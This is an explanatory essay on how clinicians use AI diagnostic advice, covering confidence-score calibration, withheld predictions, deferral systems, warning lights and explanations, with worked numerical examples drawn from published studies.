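The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers mostly agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from switching to its answer. They were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, even the lowest, so the average worker could not have used a score to find a group of cases where she should overrule it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores would improve decisions more if people knew things the AI didn't. They tested this by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from the AI in half of the conditions. This made no significant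 difference, but each of the eight conditions had only nine workers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Many models' scores are not well calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the consequences by asking 126 people to say which of three places a city photo showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

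| Average score shown | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in the confidence score reduced the benefit participants got from the advice by about 40%. Only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognised them as too high, and 29% of those who saw deflated scores recognised them as too low.

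In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the scores were too high or too low and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and the gain in accuracy did not improve significantly. Subtracting about ten points from each score would have been enough, but they also lowered their rating of how accurate the AI's predictions were, from 5.2 to 4.4 on the study's scale, although its accuracy had not changed. It would be safer for a hospital to correct a miscalibrated score before displaying it than to ask clinicians to correct it in their heads.

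### When the clinician is even less likely to be right

Some designs have the clinician decide for herself whenever the AI's confidence score falls below a threshold, such as 70%. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, object that this ignores how likely she is to be right. If the AI's score is 60% and she would get 55% of such cases right, relying on her own judgment makes an error more likely. A low score indicates that the case is hard for the AI, and the income experiment suggests that it is often hard for her too.

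She could compare the AI's score with her own confidence, but people tend to judge their own accuracy poorly. Ma and colleagues therefore had software estimate a person's accuracy, using the same kind of income task. The person first answers a few sample cases. The software works out rules that would reproduce her answers, and she edits them until they match how she thinks. For each new case, the software finds similar past cases with known answers and applies her rules to them. It estimates her chance of being right on the new case as the share of those past cases her rules get right, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

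The researchers then tested three ways of using the two estimates in an experiment with 293 online workers. One displayed both estimates. The other two changed how the advice appeared, using people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see when the AI was more likely to be right, and pushing the person to think independently when the person was more likely to be right. All three led people to rely on the AI more appropriately than showing its confidence alone did, especially when the AI was wrong, and also improved the final decisions.

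This would be harder to do in a hospital. A few rules about age and occupation can approximate someone's reasoning about incomes, but a radiologist could hardly write down rules for what she sees on a film. The hospital could instead estimate her accuracy from past readings that were later checked by CT, but it will rarely have enough of them in an area where the AI is weak. If she has read 20 such films and got 16 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. When the AI's confidence score is 70%, that range is too wide to show whether to follow her or the AI.

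### A traffic light for a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a warning that appears beside each piece of advice. They ran a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI and posted the results as a preprint in June 2026. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

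The control group saw the recommendations alone. When physicians in the other group opened the panel containing the advice, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets at the top, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Next to the recommendation, they saw a percentage rating of its accuracy and a coloured light.

According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to set the light by having three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The software would average the ratings and show red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light. Orange was meant to keep physicians alert even when the rating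 was good, and the usual safety warnings would stay on the screen with a green light.

Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial with planted errors, flawed suggestions had lowered the score by 14 points. If the errors caused a similar loss here, the warnings prevented about half of it, though the confidence interval runs from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it.

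The same physicians saw both the light and the benchmark figure, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show that the light led physicians to scrutinize the right cases. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a physician who became more suspicious of all of them could also have scored higher.

An AI that is wrong half the time is also much worse than one a hospital would want to use, and this affects what a red light means. Suppose that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. (These rates are invented.)

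| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, advice wrong | 400 | 80 |
| Red light, advice right | 50 | 90 |
| No red light, advice wrong | 100 | 20 |
| No red light, advice right | 450 | 810 |
| Share of red-light advice that is wrong | 89% | 47% |

In the trial's conditions, a physician could do well by rejecting every recommendation with a red light. With the better AI, she would reject more right answers than wrong ones by doing this. A red light also means only that the recommendation is rated below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. If that accuracy is 90%, a recommendation rated 85% gets a red light, although it may still be more likely to be right than the physician's own diagnosis. Ma and colleagues' objection to fixed thresholds applies here too.

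If a good recommendation gets a red light, the physician may discard it, but she also has a reason to look at the case again. A high rating for a wrong recommendation is probably more dangerous, because she sees what looks like agreement among several AIs and has less reason to check. She might respond like the people in the city photo experiment who saw inflated scores. They adopted more of the advice and mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong.

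Such ratings may be more common in practice than in the trial. The researchers planted the errors in the recommendations, so the rating models might not have made the same mistakes themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the GPT-5.1 rating comes from the same model that made it. The other two models may also make that mistake if they were trained on similar text. Averaging the three ratings corrects for one model's quirks but not for an error all three share. To find out how well the light works, researchers would need to test it on errors the chatbot makes itself.

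### When the software withholds its prediction

Selective prediction withholds AI predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that the clinician can't follow them. To decide what to withhold, the software usually needs an estimate of its own reliability, such as a confidence score, and a cut-off. Most evaluations have been simulations that assume a clinician who receives no prediction will decide exactly as she would without any AI.

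Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them in hospital medicine. The study used cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. As in Jabbour's 2023 experiment, clinicians judged three possible causes for each patient, but this time they also chose whether to give the standard treatment for each cause (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD).

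Every clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the researchers had identified at least one of the AI's three predictions as likely to mislead. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software withheld the ones likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking at the patients' true diagnoses, and they included a few correct predictions because a real system would make some mistakes. Only about 10% of the withheld predictions were correct.

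The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy. Clinicians were then right 55% of the time, compared with 62% without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the improvement came entirely from fewer unnecessary treatments. Clinicians still missed significantly more necessary treatments than they did without AI. When a patient needed treatment, the misleading prediction was usually falsely reassuring, and telling clinicians that the model was deferring led to just as many missed treatments.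 Missed diagnoses followed a similar pattern.

Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous. A real system would also have to choose which predictions to withhold without knowing the diagnoses, so it would hide more good predictions and show more bad ones.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between the first column and the others. But tired clinicians would probably make more errors of both kinds, and unnecessary treatments barely changed when the software withheld its predictions.

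The effect seemed to depend on experience. When the software withheld its predictions, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Still, the difference suggests that training might help. That training would have to do more than define the message, because all the clinicians in this group had already confirmed that they understood it by ticking a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

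### Why silence is information

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily, so they gave the others less thought. In an earlier experiment on a conservation task, Bondi and colleagues found that withholding predictions did reduce the harm from an inaccurate AI. Participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so no visible prediction could draw attention away from a withheld one.

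In some systems, a withheld prediction is evidence, but it may point the opposite way from what a clinician assumes. In an invented example, 100 of 500 patients have a disease, and the software withholds its prediction whenever its score is close to the middle.

| Software's output | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70 | 20 | 78% |
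| Withheld | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Negative | 10 | 320 | 3% |

Before seeing the output, the clinician puts the chance of disease at 20%. A withheld prediction should raise it slightly, to 25%, because 20% of patients with the disease have scores close to the middle, compared with 15% of those without it. If she treats the withheld prediction as a negative result, she will put the chance at 3% and may send home a patient who needs a test.

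A withheld prediction would tell the radiologist nothing about the disease if the decision to withhold it depended only on something she already knew. For example, a hospital could withhold the pneumothorax software's output on every film of a patient lying flat. She would know why the output was missing and could infer nothing from that about the patient's lung. But she would also lose the software's marks, which are still good evidence of trapped air on those films.

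The hospital could instead keep the marks and replace each blank with a warning that the software can't rule out a pneumothorax at the base of the lung. At the least, the display must show her whether the software found nothing or withheld its result. If the screen is blank in both cases, she can't tell whether to be reassured.

### Software that chooses who decides

Some systems go further and decide whether the AI or the clinician should handle each case. Researchers call this learning to defer, because the system learns from past cases when to leave a case to the clinician. One example is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and their collaborators published in 2023. It uses the AI's confidence score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis from each past case to find the range of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI. It then sends new cases in that range to a clinician.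 In a retrospective test on UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual process with human readers, without missing more cancers.

An invented example with 1,000 films shows where such a gain comes from. In this example, the score is the AI's estimate of the chance of disease.

| AI's score | Films | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 98% | 95% | AI |
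| Middle | 200 | 65% | 80% | Clinician |
| High | 200 | 90% | 85% | AI |

The AI alone gets 898 films right and the clinician alone gets 900. If each film goes to whichever of them does better in that band, they get 928 right. This method takes the clinician's accuracy into account, as Ma and colleagues recommend, while comparing the AI's score with a fixed cut-off does not.

The calculation assumes that the radiologist will do as well on the films the system sends her as she did in the archive, where she read every film and received no message about the AI. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. Clinicians in their study were right in 55% of decisions when the software deferred, compared with 62% without AI. If the radiologist's accuracy on the middle films fell by the same seven percentage points, the total would fall from 928 to 914, halving the gain over working alone.

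The system also relies on the clinician being similar to those it learned from. If it learned from pooled readings, it will send the same films to a junior doctor as to a senior one, even if the junior doctor is right on only 60% of them. Ma and colleagues' method avoids this by estimating each clinician's accuracy separately, but it needs data on each one.

A confident AI in a weak area poses a worse problem. The software was right on 900 of the 1,000 films it scored at 90%, so if the clinician is right on 80% of such films, the system will assign them all to the AI. But 200 of those films fall in the weak area, where the AI is right on 120 and the clinician would have been right on 160. As a result, 40 fewer of those films are read correctly, and if the AI's decision is final, no clinician checks them. Adding the patient's position to the system's training data could prevent this.

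### Vigilance on the cases without a warning

When software marks some cases as doubtful, clinicians may check the others less, and up to a point they should. In the earlier traffic light example, if the AI is wrong one time in ten, only 2.4% of the recommendations without a red light are wrong, so they need less checking than they would if no cases were marked.

The experiments give some sign that people are less careful when the AI is confident or gives no warning. In the income experiment, scores made workers rely more on the AI overall, almost entirely when its confidence was high. At low confidence, the scores made them only slightly more cautious, if at all. Cabrera and colleagues' participants also seemed to rely more on the AI for hotel reviews without a warning, although that difference was not significant. These experiments don't show how clinicians would behave after months of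 using such a system, when warnings have become routine.

Whether relaxing does harm depends mainly on how many of the AI's errors the warnings cover. Let *s* be the share of errors that carry a warning. Without any warnings, the clinician catches a share *k* of all errors. With them, she catches a share *k*<sub>w</sub> of the errors that carry one and *k*<sub>n</sub> of the rest. The warnings help her catch more errors overall only if

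$$s\,k_w + (1-s)\,k_n > k$$

Suppose she catches 40% of errors without warnings, and 70% of the errors that carry one.

| Errors with a warning, out of 100 | Caught if she still catches 40% of the rest | Caught if she catches only 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 58 |
| 30 | 49 | 28 |

If the warnings cover 80 of the 100 errors, she catches more errors than she would without warnings, even if she almost stops checking unflagged cases. If they cover only 30, she catches 28 errors, compared with 40 without warnings. With these figures, the warnings have to cover more than half of the errors to make up for her checking unflagged cases less carefully.

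Average coverage can again hide a weak area. The warnings might cover 80% of the AI's errors overall but almost none of those on films of patients lying flat, because the AI's confidence is high on those films too. A radiologist who has learned to relax when she sees no warning would catch only about 10% of the errors there, compared with 40% before the hospital installed the system. Before turning on the warnings, the hospital should count how many of the AI's errors they cover in each known weak area.

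## Why a clinician and an AI disagree, and when the clinician should change her mind

A warning can alert the radiologist that the software may be wrong about a film, but it doesn't explain why she and the software disagree. If the software missed the deep angle at the base of the lung, its blank screen is no evidence against what she saw. If it detected the angle but gave it little weight, she has to consider whether she or the software is better at interpreting such angles.

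*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; since revised) works out how a doctor who reasons perfectly should respond in each situation. It is pure theory, so it shows what follows from its assumptions, not how doctors behave.

### Two places, only one of which matters

In the model, an abnormality can appear in two places on a scan, the left and the right. One side is relevant, meaning that it shows an abnormality exactly when the patient has the disease. The other shows abnormalities by chance. Nobody knows for certain which side is relevant, and at the outset both are equally likely.

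The doctor and the AI can each make two kinds of mistake. They can miss an abnormality (a failure of detection) or be wrong about which place is relevant (a failure of judgement). Neither ever detects an abnormality that isn't there. Each answers "disease" only after detecting an abnormality in the place they judge relevant.

Suppose the doctor judges the left to be relevant, finds nothing there and answers "no disease", but the AI answers "disease". They have an attention difference if the AI detected an abnormality on the left. They have a comprehension difference if the AI also found nothing on the left, because its answer must then be based on an abnormality on the right. The model's definition of an attention difference is a little narrower than the ordinary idea of missing a sign. If the doctor overlooked an abnormality on the right, the difference is still one of comprehension, because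 she would have dismissed it anyway.

Let *d* be the probability of disease and *n* the probability that the irrelevant place shows an abnormality. Let $j_D$ and $j_A$ be the probabilities that the doctor and the AI correctly judge which place is relevant. In a comprehension difference, if we ignore the small chance that both missed something on the left, only two explanations are possible. Either the right is relevant, the patient has the disease and the doctor misjudged, or the left is relevant, the patient is healthy and the AI misjudged. Dividing the probability of the first by that of the second gives the odds of disease:

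$$\frac{d(1-n)}{(1-d)\,n}\times\frac{1-j_D}{j_D}\times\frac{j_A}{1-j_A}$$

The first factor is the evidence from the scan. Li and colleagues assume that disease is at least as common as a chance abnormality, so this factor is never below 1. The second factor shrinks as the doctor's judgement improves, so a doctor with good enough judgement should keep her diagnosis. The third factor grows as the AI's judgement improves, so a better AI can persuade doctors with better judgement.

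Now take an attention difference in which the doctor saw nothing on either side, while the AI detected an abnormality on the left and also judged the left to be relevant. With the same simplification, the odds become

$$\frac{d(1-n)}{(1-d)\,n}\times\frac{j_D}{1-j_D}\times\frac{j_A}{1-j_A}$$

The doctor's factor is now inverted. She already believed the left was the place to look, so the better her judgement, the more an abnormality there should persuade her. The model also assumes that neither party's judgement is worse than a coin toss, so no factor can be below 1, and any doctor should change her answer, however skilled she is. If she had already seen an abnormality on the right, the AI's finding on the left would settle the question, because the relevant place must be one of the two and both would be abnormal.

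### A worked example

These figures are invented, but the calculations use the paper's formulas. The disease affects 30% of patients, and the irrelevant place shows an abnormality in 20% of patients. The doctor detects 70% of abnormalities and correctly identifies the relevant place 90% of the time. The AI detects 90% of abnormalities and correctly identifies the relevant place 80% of the time. The doctor sees an abnormality on the right, judges that only the left matters and answers "no disease". On her own, she would put the chance of disease at 25%, but the AI answers "disease".

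If she learns that she and the AI differ only in judgement, the first formula gives odds of 0.24/0.14 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.76, or a 43% chance of disease. Allowing for an abnormality on the left that both missed raises this to 44%, so she should keep her diagnosis. If she learns that the AI detected an abnormality on the left, she can be certain of disease.

If she sees only the AI's verdict, she has to consider both possibilities. The table shows how often each would occur.

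| Why they disagree | Disagreements | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI detected an abnormality on the left that she missed | 281 | 281 | 0 |
| They differ only in judgement | 719 | 315 | 404 |
| All | 1,000 | 596 | 404 |

There is a 28% chance that the AI detected something she missed. This raises her estimate of the probability of disease from 44% to 60%, so she should switch. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect, and it is stronger for doctors who miss more abnormalities, since they have more reason to think they missed something.

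The AI persuades her even though her judgement is more reliable than its own. With these figures, a doctor who sees only the AI's verdict should change her mind if her own judgement is right no more than 95% of the time. If she knows that they disagree because of a difference in comprehension, the limit falls to 87%, which is still above the AI's 80%. The scan explains the difference between 87% and 80%, because an abnormality on the right alone is more likely if the right is the relevant side.

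### Two AIs with the same accuracy

Suppose the AI's judgement is right only 65% of the time. The doctor should then put the chance of disease at 27% if she knows she and the AI differ in judgement, and at 43% if she sees only the AI's verdict. She keeps her diagnosis in both cases, but would still change it if shown an abnormality she had missed on the left.

Another AI's judgement is right 80% of the time, but it detects only 67% of abnormalities. Each of these weaker AIs is right on 85% of patients overall, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would consider them equally good.

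| AI's detection | AI's judgement | AI's accuracy | Chance of disease, verdict only | Known to differ in judgement | AI detected a sign she missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 44% | 100% |
| 90% | 65% | 85% | 43% | 27% | 100% |
| 67% | 80% | 85% | 60% | 45% | 100% |

An AI that tends to miss signs of disease answers "disease" less often, but each such answer is still equally strong evidence of disease, whereas the answer is weaker evidence if the AI tends to misinterpret the signs. A behaviour description should therefore also state which of these errors the AI tends to make.

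The Tokyo software's misses suggest that it is weak at detection, while the research model that did better on pneumothoraces with a chest drain seems weak at judgement. If that model gives a high score to a film with a drain, the score may reflect little more than the drain itself, which the radiologist can already see.

### When the AI finds nothing

The radiologist with the blank screen is in the opposite position, because she suspects disease and the software reports none. To model her case with the original figures, suppose the doctor detects an abnormality on the left, judges it relevant, and sees nothing on the right. On her own, she puts the chance of disease at 94%, but the AI answers "no disease".

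If she learns that the AI also judged the left to be relevant but missed the abnormality, her confidence should rise to 98%. The AI's judgement of relevance supports hers, and its failure to detect something she has seen is not evidence against her. If she learns that it judged the right to be relevant and found nothing there, her confidence should fall to 80%. If she sees only the AI's verdict, her confidence should be 84%.

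She keeps her diagnosis in all three situations. A comprehension difference would change her mind only if her own judgement were right less than about 70% of the time. For a verdict without reasons, the threshold is about 62%. Hiding the reasons therefore makes a negative answer less persuasive, although it made the positive answer in the first example more persuasive.

The AI's hidden reasons can matter even when the doctor and the AI agree. Suppose she sees nothing on either side, and the AI detects an abnormality on the left but judges it irrelevant. Both answer "no disease". If she sees only the AI's answer, she puts the chance of disease at 3%. If the display also shows the abnormality, she puts it at 80%, because she considers the left side relevant. With these figures, this situation arises in about 15 of every 1,000 patients, 12 of whom have the disease.

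Software that marks only what it rates as suspicious hides findings that it detected but scored below its threshold. Showing these with a fainter mark would let the radiologist see whether the software had missed the deep angle or discounted it. But the fainter marks would also clutter the screen with harmless findings, and the model does not account for the time and effort she would spend inspecting them.

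### Hiding the reasons to protect a reputation

Li and colleagues point out that hiding an AI's reasons from a doctor normally makes decisions worse. A manufacturer might still be tempted to hide them, because a verdict alone can persuade a doctor who would reject the reasons behind it. In the first example, of the 1,000 disagreements, a doctor who sees the reasons follows the AI in 281 and is right in 685. If she sees only the verdict, she follows the AI in all 1,000 and is right in 596.

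Hiding the AI's reasons doesn't always make a positive answer more persuasive. When the AI's judgement was right only 65% of the time, the doctor would never follow its verdict without reasons in this situation, and would be right in 568 of 1,000 disagreements. With the reasons, she would follow it whenever it had found something she missed, and would be right in 790 of 1,000.

Hiding the AI's reasons can improve accuracy if doctors also want to protect their reputations. Li and colleagues imagine strong doctors, who always judge correctly which place is relevant, and weaker doctors, who judge this less well than the AI. A superior can see the doctor's first diagnosis, her final diagnosis and everything the AI displays. The doctor cares only about appearing strong.

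When the display shows that a doctor and the AI disagree because they interpret the same findings differently, a strong doctor overrules the AI. A weaker doctor would do better to follow it, but she overrules it too, because following it would reveal that she is less skilled. When the display shows only the AI's verdict, even a strong doctor may follow it, because the AI may have detected something she missed. A weaker doctor can then follow it without revealing her lack of skill.

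Suppose that the AI's judgement is right 90% of the time and the weaker doctors' judgement 85%, with everything else as in the first example. In a visible comprehension difference like the one above, a weaker doctor should put the chance of disease at 73%, but she answers "no disease" to look strong. A strong doctor who sees only the AI's verdict puts the chance at 56% and follows the AI, so the weaker doctor does too. Over all patients, hiding the AI's reasons raises the weaker doctors' accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and lowers the strong doctors' by 1.9, so it improves average accuracy only if fewer than about half of the doctors are strong.

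Even that modest gain requires an AI whose judgement is right at least about 87% of the time. Below that, a strong doctor who had seen an abnormality on the right would reject the bare verdict, and the weaker doctors would copy her. The gain may also disappear if the superior later audits decisions in a way that weaker doctors can't fake, because strong doctors could then show their skill by overruling the AI.

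Concern for reputation is a plausible motive. Li and colleagues cite two studies, from 2007 and 2013, in which people thought less of physicians who used computerised decision aids. They also cite a 2025 paper by Almog, which found that people used AI less when their reliance on it was more visible to others. These studies support the idea that doctors have a reputation to protect, but they don't show that hiding the AI's reasons would improve diagnoses. Fear of a lawsuit could also make a doctor worry about how a change of mind looks on the record.

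A hospital could also let doctors consult the AI privately, so that superiors see only the final decision. Li and colleagues prove that this can improve accuracy while keeping the AI's reasons visible, although their proof covers only the case where disease and chance abnormalities are equally common. Private consultation conflicts with recording first readings, which a hospital must do to measure over-reliance. As a compromise, the hospital could store the first readings for research and keep them out of performance reviews.

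Li and colleagues describe another way hidden reasons could help. A doctor who can't see why the AI disagrees has more reason to look for further evidence, such as another test. But their example assumes an AI that detects no abnormalities, and they extend the argument only to AIs that detect very few, so it has little bearing on software meant to find abnormalities on scans.

The philosophical paper *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that clinicians should be shown an AI's reasons, because they need to understand how it reached its recommendation to decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. It also holds that doing so can improve their practice. Li and colleagues' model can't capture that benefit, because its doctor makes a single decision and her skills never change.

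### Marks on things that are not there

An attention difference is so persuasive in the model because neither party ever detects an abnormality that isn't there. Real software does make such false detections. Li and colleagues prove that their main results still hold if these errors are rare enough, but their limit is extremely strict. With the figures in the first example, the doctor can make only about one false detection per 100,000 places without an abnormality. The results may well hold at higher rates, since the proof shows only that staying below the limit is sufficient.

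In the first example, suppose the AI also judges the left side to be relevant and marks an abnormality there, but it also marks 5% of places where there is nothing. The doctor's probability of disease is then 71% instead of 100%. If this false-mark rate is above about 12%, the mark should no longer change her mind. The Tokyo software marked about 6% of the sides without a pneumothorax, so false marks are common enough to matter. If the doctor and the AI never missed anything but sometimes detected things that weren't there, the main result would reverse, and hiding the reasons would make a positive answer less persuasive.

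False marks can also be hard to classify as failures of attention or comprehension. The Tokyo software, for example, marked skin folds. It misinterpreted a real sign if the sign is "a thin line on the film", but detected something that wasn't there if the sign is "the edge of a collapsed lung". Anyone sorting a hospital's disagreements into the two kinds would first have to decide what counts as a sign.

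### What radiologists do with an unexpected mark

Doctors don't have to trust an AI's mark on an image, because they can look at the marked spot again. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes radiologists doing this. In 2019, the researchers began ten months of fieldwork in a large US teaching hospital, where they observed 40 radiologists for over 500 hours and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI, for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age. In each, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, and the software gave no reasons for its results.

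The lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's results, while radiologists in the other two departments mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought. Li and colleagues say the contrast between lung and breast supports their model. They argue that checking a scan for lung nodules depends mostly on spotting them, whereas breast imaging depends more on interpreting the image, so disagreements about breast images are more often comprehension differences.

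The observations from the lung department only partly fit this. In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed there, the software's result differed from the radiologist's first opinion, usually because the software had circled extra areas. To decide whether they had missed something, the radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist with three unexpected circles accepted two and rejected the third. Another found that both of his marked normal bone protruding from the chest wall.

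Spotting nodules also involved more judgement than Li and colleagues suggest. A CT scan of the chest can show hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue or bone, and the radiologists often hesitated over whether something they could see was a nodule or a blood vessel. So when the AI marked a spot that the radiologists had not, they may have missed it, or they may have seen it and dismissed it.

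Lebovitz and colleagues explain the contrast between departments differently. The lung radiologists had ways of investigating the AI's result and relating it to their own, and they were willing to spend time on this despite a heavy workload. They also worked from CT scans, which offer many thin slices to examine, while the other departments relied on mammograms and X-rays, which allowed a different depth of analysis. Three departments in one hospital are too few to separate these explanations from Li and colleagues' account. Observing radiologists at work also can't establish whether the lung department's changes of mind made its diagnoses more accurate.

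The fieldwork suggests that disagreements are easier to resolve when they arise because the radiologist overlooked something. When the software circles a spot, she can inspect it within seconds and often settle the matter herself. If she has already examined the spot and dismissed it, another look may tell her nothing new. She then has to weigh her own judgement against the AI's, which requires some idea of how good each is.

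Real doctors have to estimate the two figures that the doctor in the model knows exactly. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting medical diagnosis decisions*, studied how physicians handle this in experiments with 68 novices and 12 experienced physicians. The participants diagnosed patients with the help of an AI that gave both correct and incorrect advice. The researchers analysed the participants' think-aloud comments, interviews and questionnaires.

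Jussupow and colleagues distinguish self-monitoring, in which a physician tracks how well she is reasoning, from system-monitoring, in which she tracks how well the AI is performing. Wrong diagnoses often resulted from failures in either. Some physicians decided based on their beliefs instead of the patient's data, and others searched for information too superficially. The study relies mainly on what physicians said about their thinking, so it is better evidence of how these failures happen than of how common they are.

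In the model, poor self-monitoring mainly affects comprehension differences. Suppose the doctor in the first example believes her judgement is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. If she learns that she and the AI differ only in judgement, she will put the chance of disease at 18% instead of 44%. If she sees only the AI's verdict, she will put it at 47% instead of 60% and wrongly keep her diagnosis. Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence increases the persuasive advantage of hiding the reasons, but here she is too overconfident for the bare verdict to persuade her either.

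An abnormality on the left would still persuade her completely, because she can recognise that she missed something without rating her own judgement. When she disagrees with the AI, she should therefore first check whether it found a sign she overlooked. If it didn't, she should change her mind only if there is evidence that it interprets this kind of sign in this kind of patient better than she does.

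## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors

A radiologist can't tell from the AI's verdict alone whether it detected a sign she overlooked. An explanation might show her, but it can also change her decision without giving her any evidence about whether the AI is right.

The clinician in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and the AI is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of cases in its weak area. Suppose that without explanations she accepts half of the advice she disagrees with, whether it is right or wrong. A persuasive explanation might raise that to 70%, again whether the advice is right or wrong. A revealing explanation would help her tell right advice from wrong, so she might accept 70% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong.

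| Correct final answers among disagreements, per 1,000 patients | Ordinary cases (208 disagreements) | Weak area (88 disagreements) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 104 | 44 |
| Persuasive explanation | 120 | 36 |
| Revealing explanation | 146 | 62 |

With the persuasive explanation, she gets 16 more patients right in ordinary cases but 8 fewer in the weak area. A hospital that measured only her average would conclude that explanations work. Whether an explanation reveals an error also depends on who reads it. A dermatologist can see that a mole's border is regular when the explanation calls it irregular, but a patient may not.

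### Heatmaps, similar cases and written reasons

A heatmap lets the radiologist check whether the software relied on the lung or on a chest drain, but not what it identified there. A skin fold and the edge of a collapsed lung would produce much the same patch of colour. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that some heatmaps change substantially when the image changes slightly, while others highlight broad regions instead of the precise structure.

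Software can also show past cases with a known diagnosis beside the new one. The clinician can then compare the images herself, a skill she already has. But the software usually picks cases that match its own diagnosis, so even a wrong diagnosis comes with examples that seem to support it.

A large language model can explain its advice in ordinary prose. One exam question in a 2025 experiment described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, raised cholesterol and very high triglycerides (another blood fat). The AI favoured atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, over fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. Its explanation quoted his blood results correctly, so a student who checked them would have found no error. But the choice depended on which problem to treat first, and the explanation gave no reason for its claim that statins take priority.

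Written reasons may also have little to do with how the AI reached its answer, especially when one model makes the diagnosis and another writes the text. Li and colleagues argue that hiding an AI's reasons normally makes decisions worse, but their argument depends on the displayed reasons being the ones the AI used.

### Written reasons for choosing a drug

The heart patient comes from *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital each answered 15 exam questions, making 3,855 decisions in all. For each question, a student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. About half the students received written reasons with the advice. GPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions, and the students had scored 62% on a preliminary test without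 it. Accuracy here means the share of points a student finally gave to the right drug.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice with reasons | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the reasons | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right (73% of cases) and took away 4.9 points when it was wrong (27%), for a net gain of 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points. They helped overall because the AI was usually right, but they also made clinicians more likely to accept its errors.

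The effect depended heavily on whether the student's first answer was right.

| Effect of the reasons | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | +0.6 points | −14.4 points |
| First answer wrong | +13.9 points | −1.3 points |

The AI's reasons reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance by similar amounts. Students who started with the right drug and then received wrong advice ended with an average of only 36% on the right drug when the advice came without reasons, and 21% when it came with them.

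### What this implies for a weak area

Khanna and colleagues did not test the students in an area where the AI is weak, so these figures are extrapolations. If the average benefit of the reasons when the AI is right and their average harm when it is wrong stayed the same as the AI's accuracy fell, the net gain would reach zero at 44% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the reasons would still add 1.8 points.

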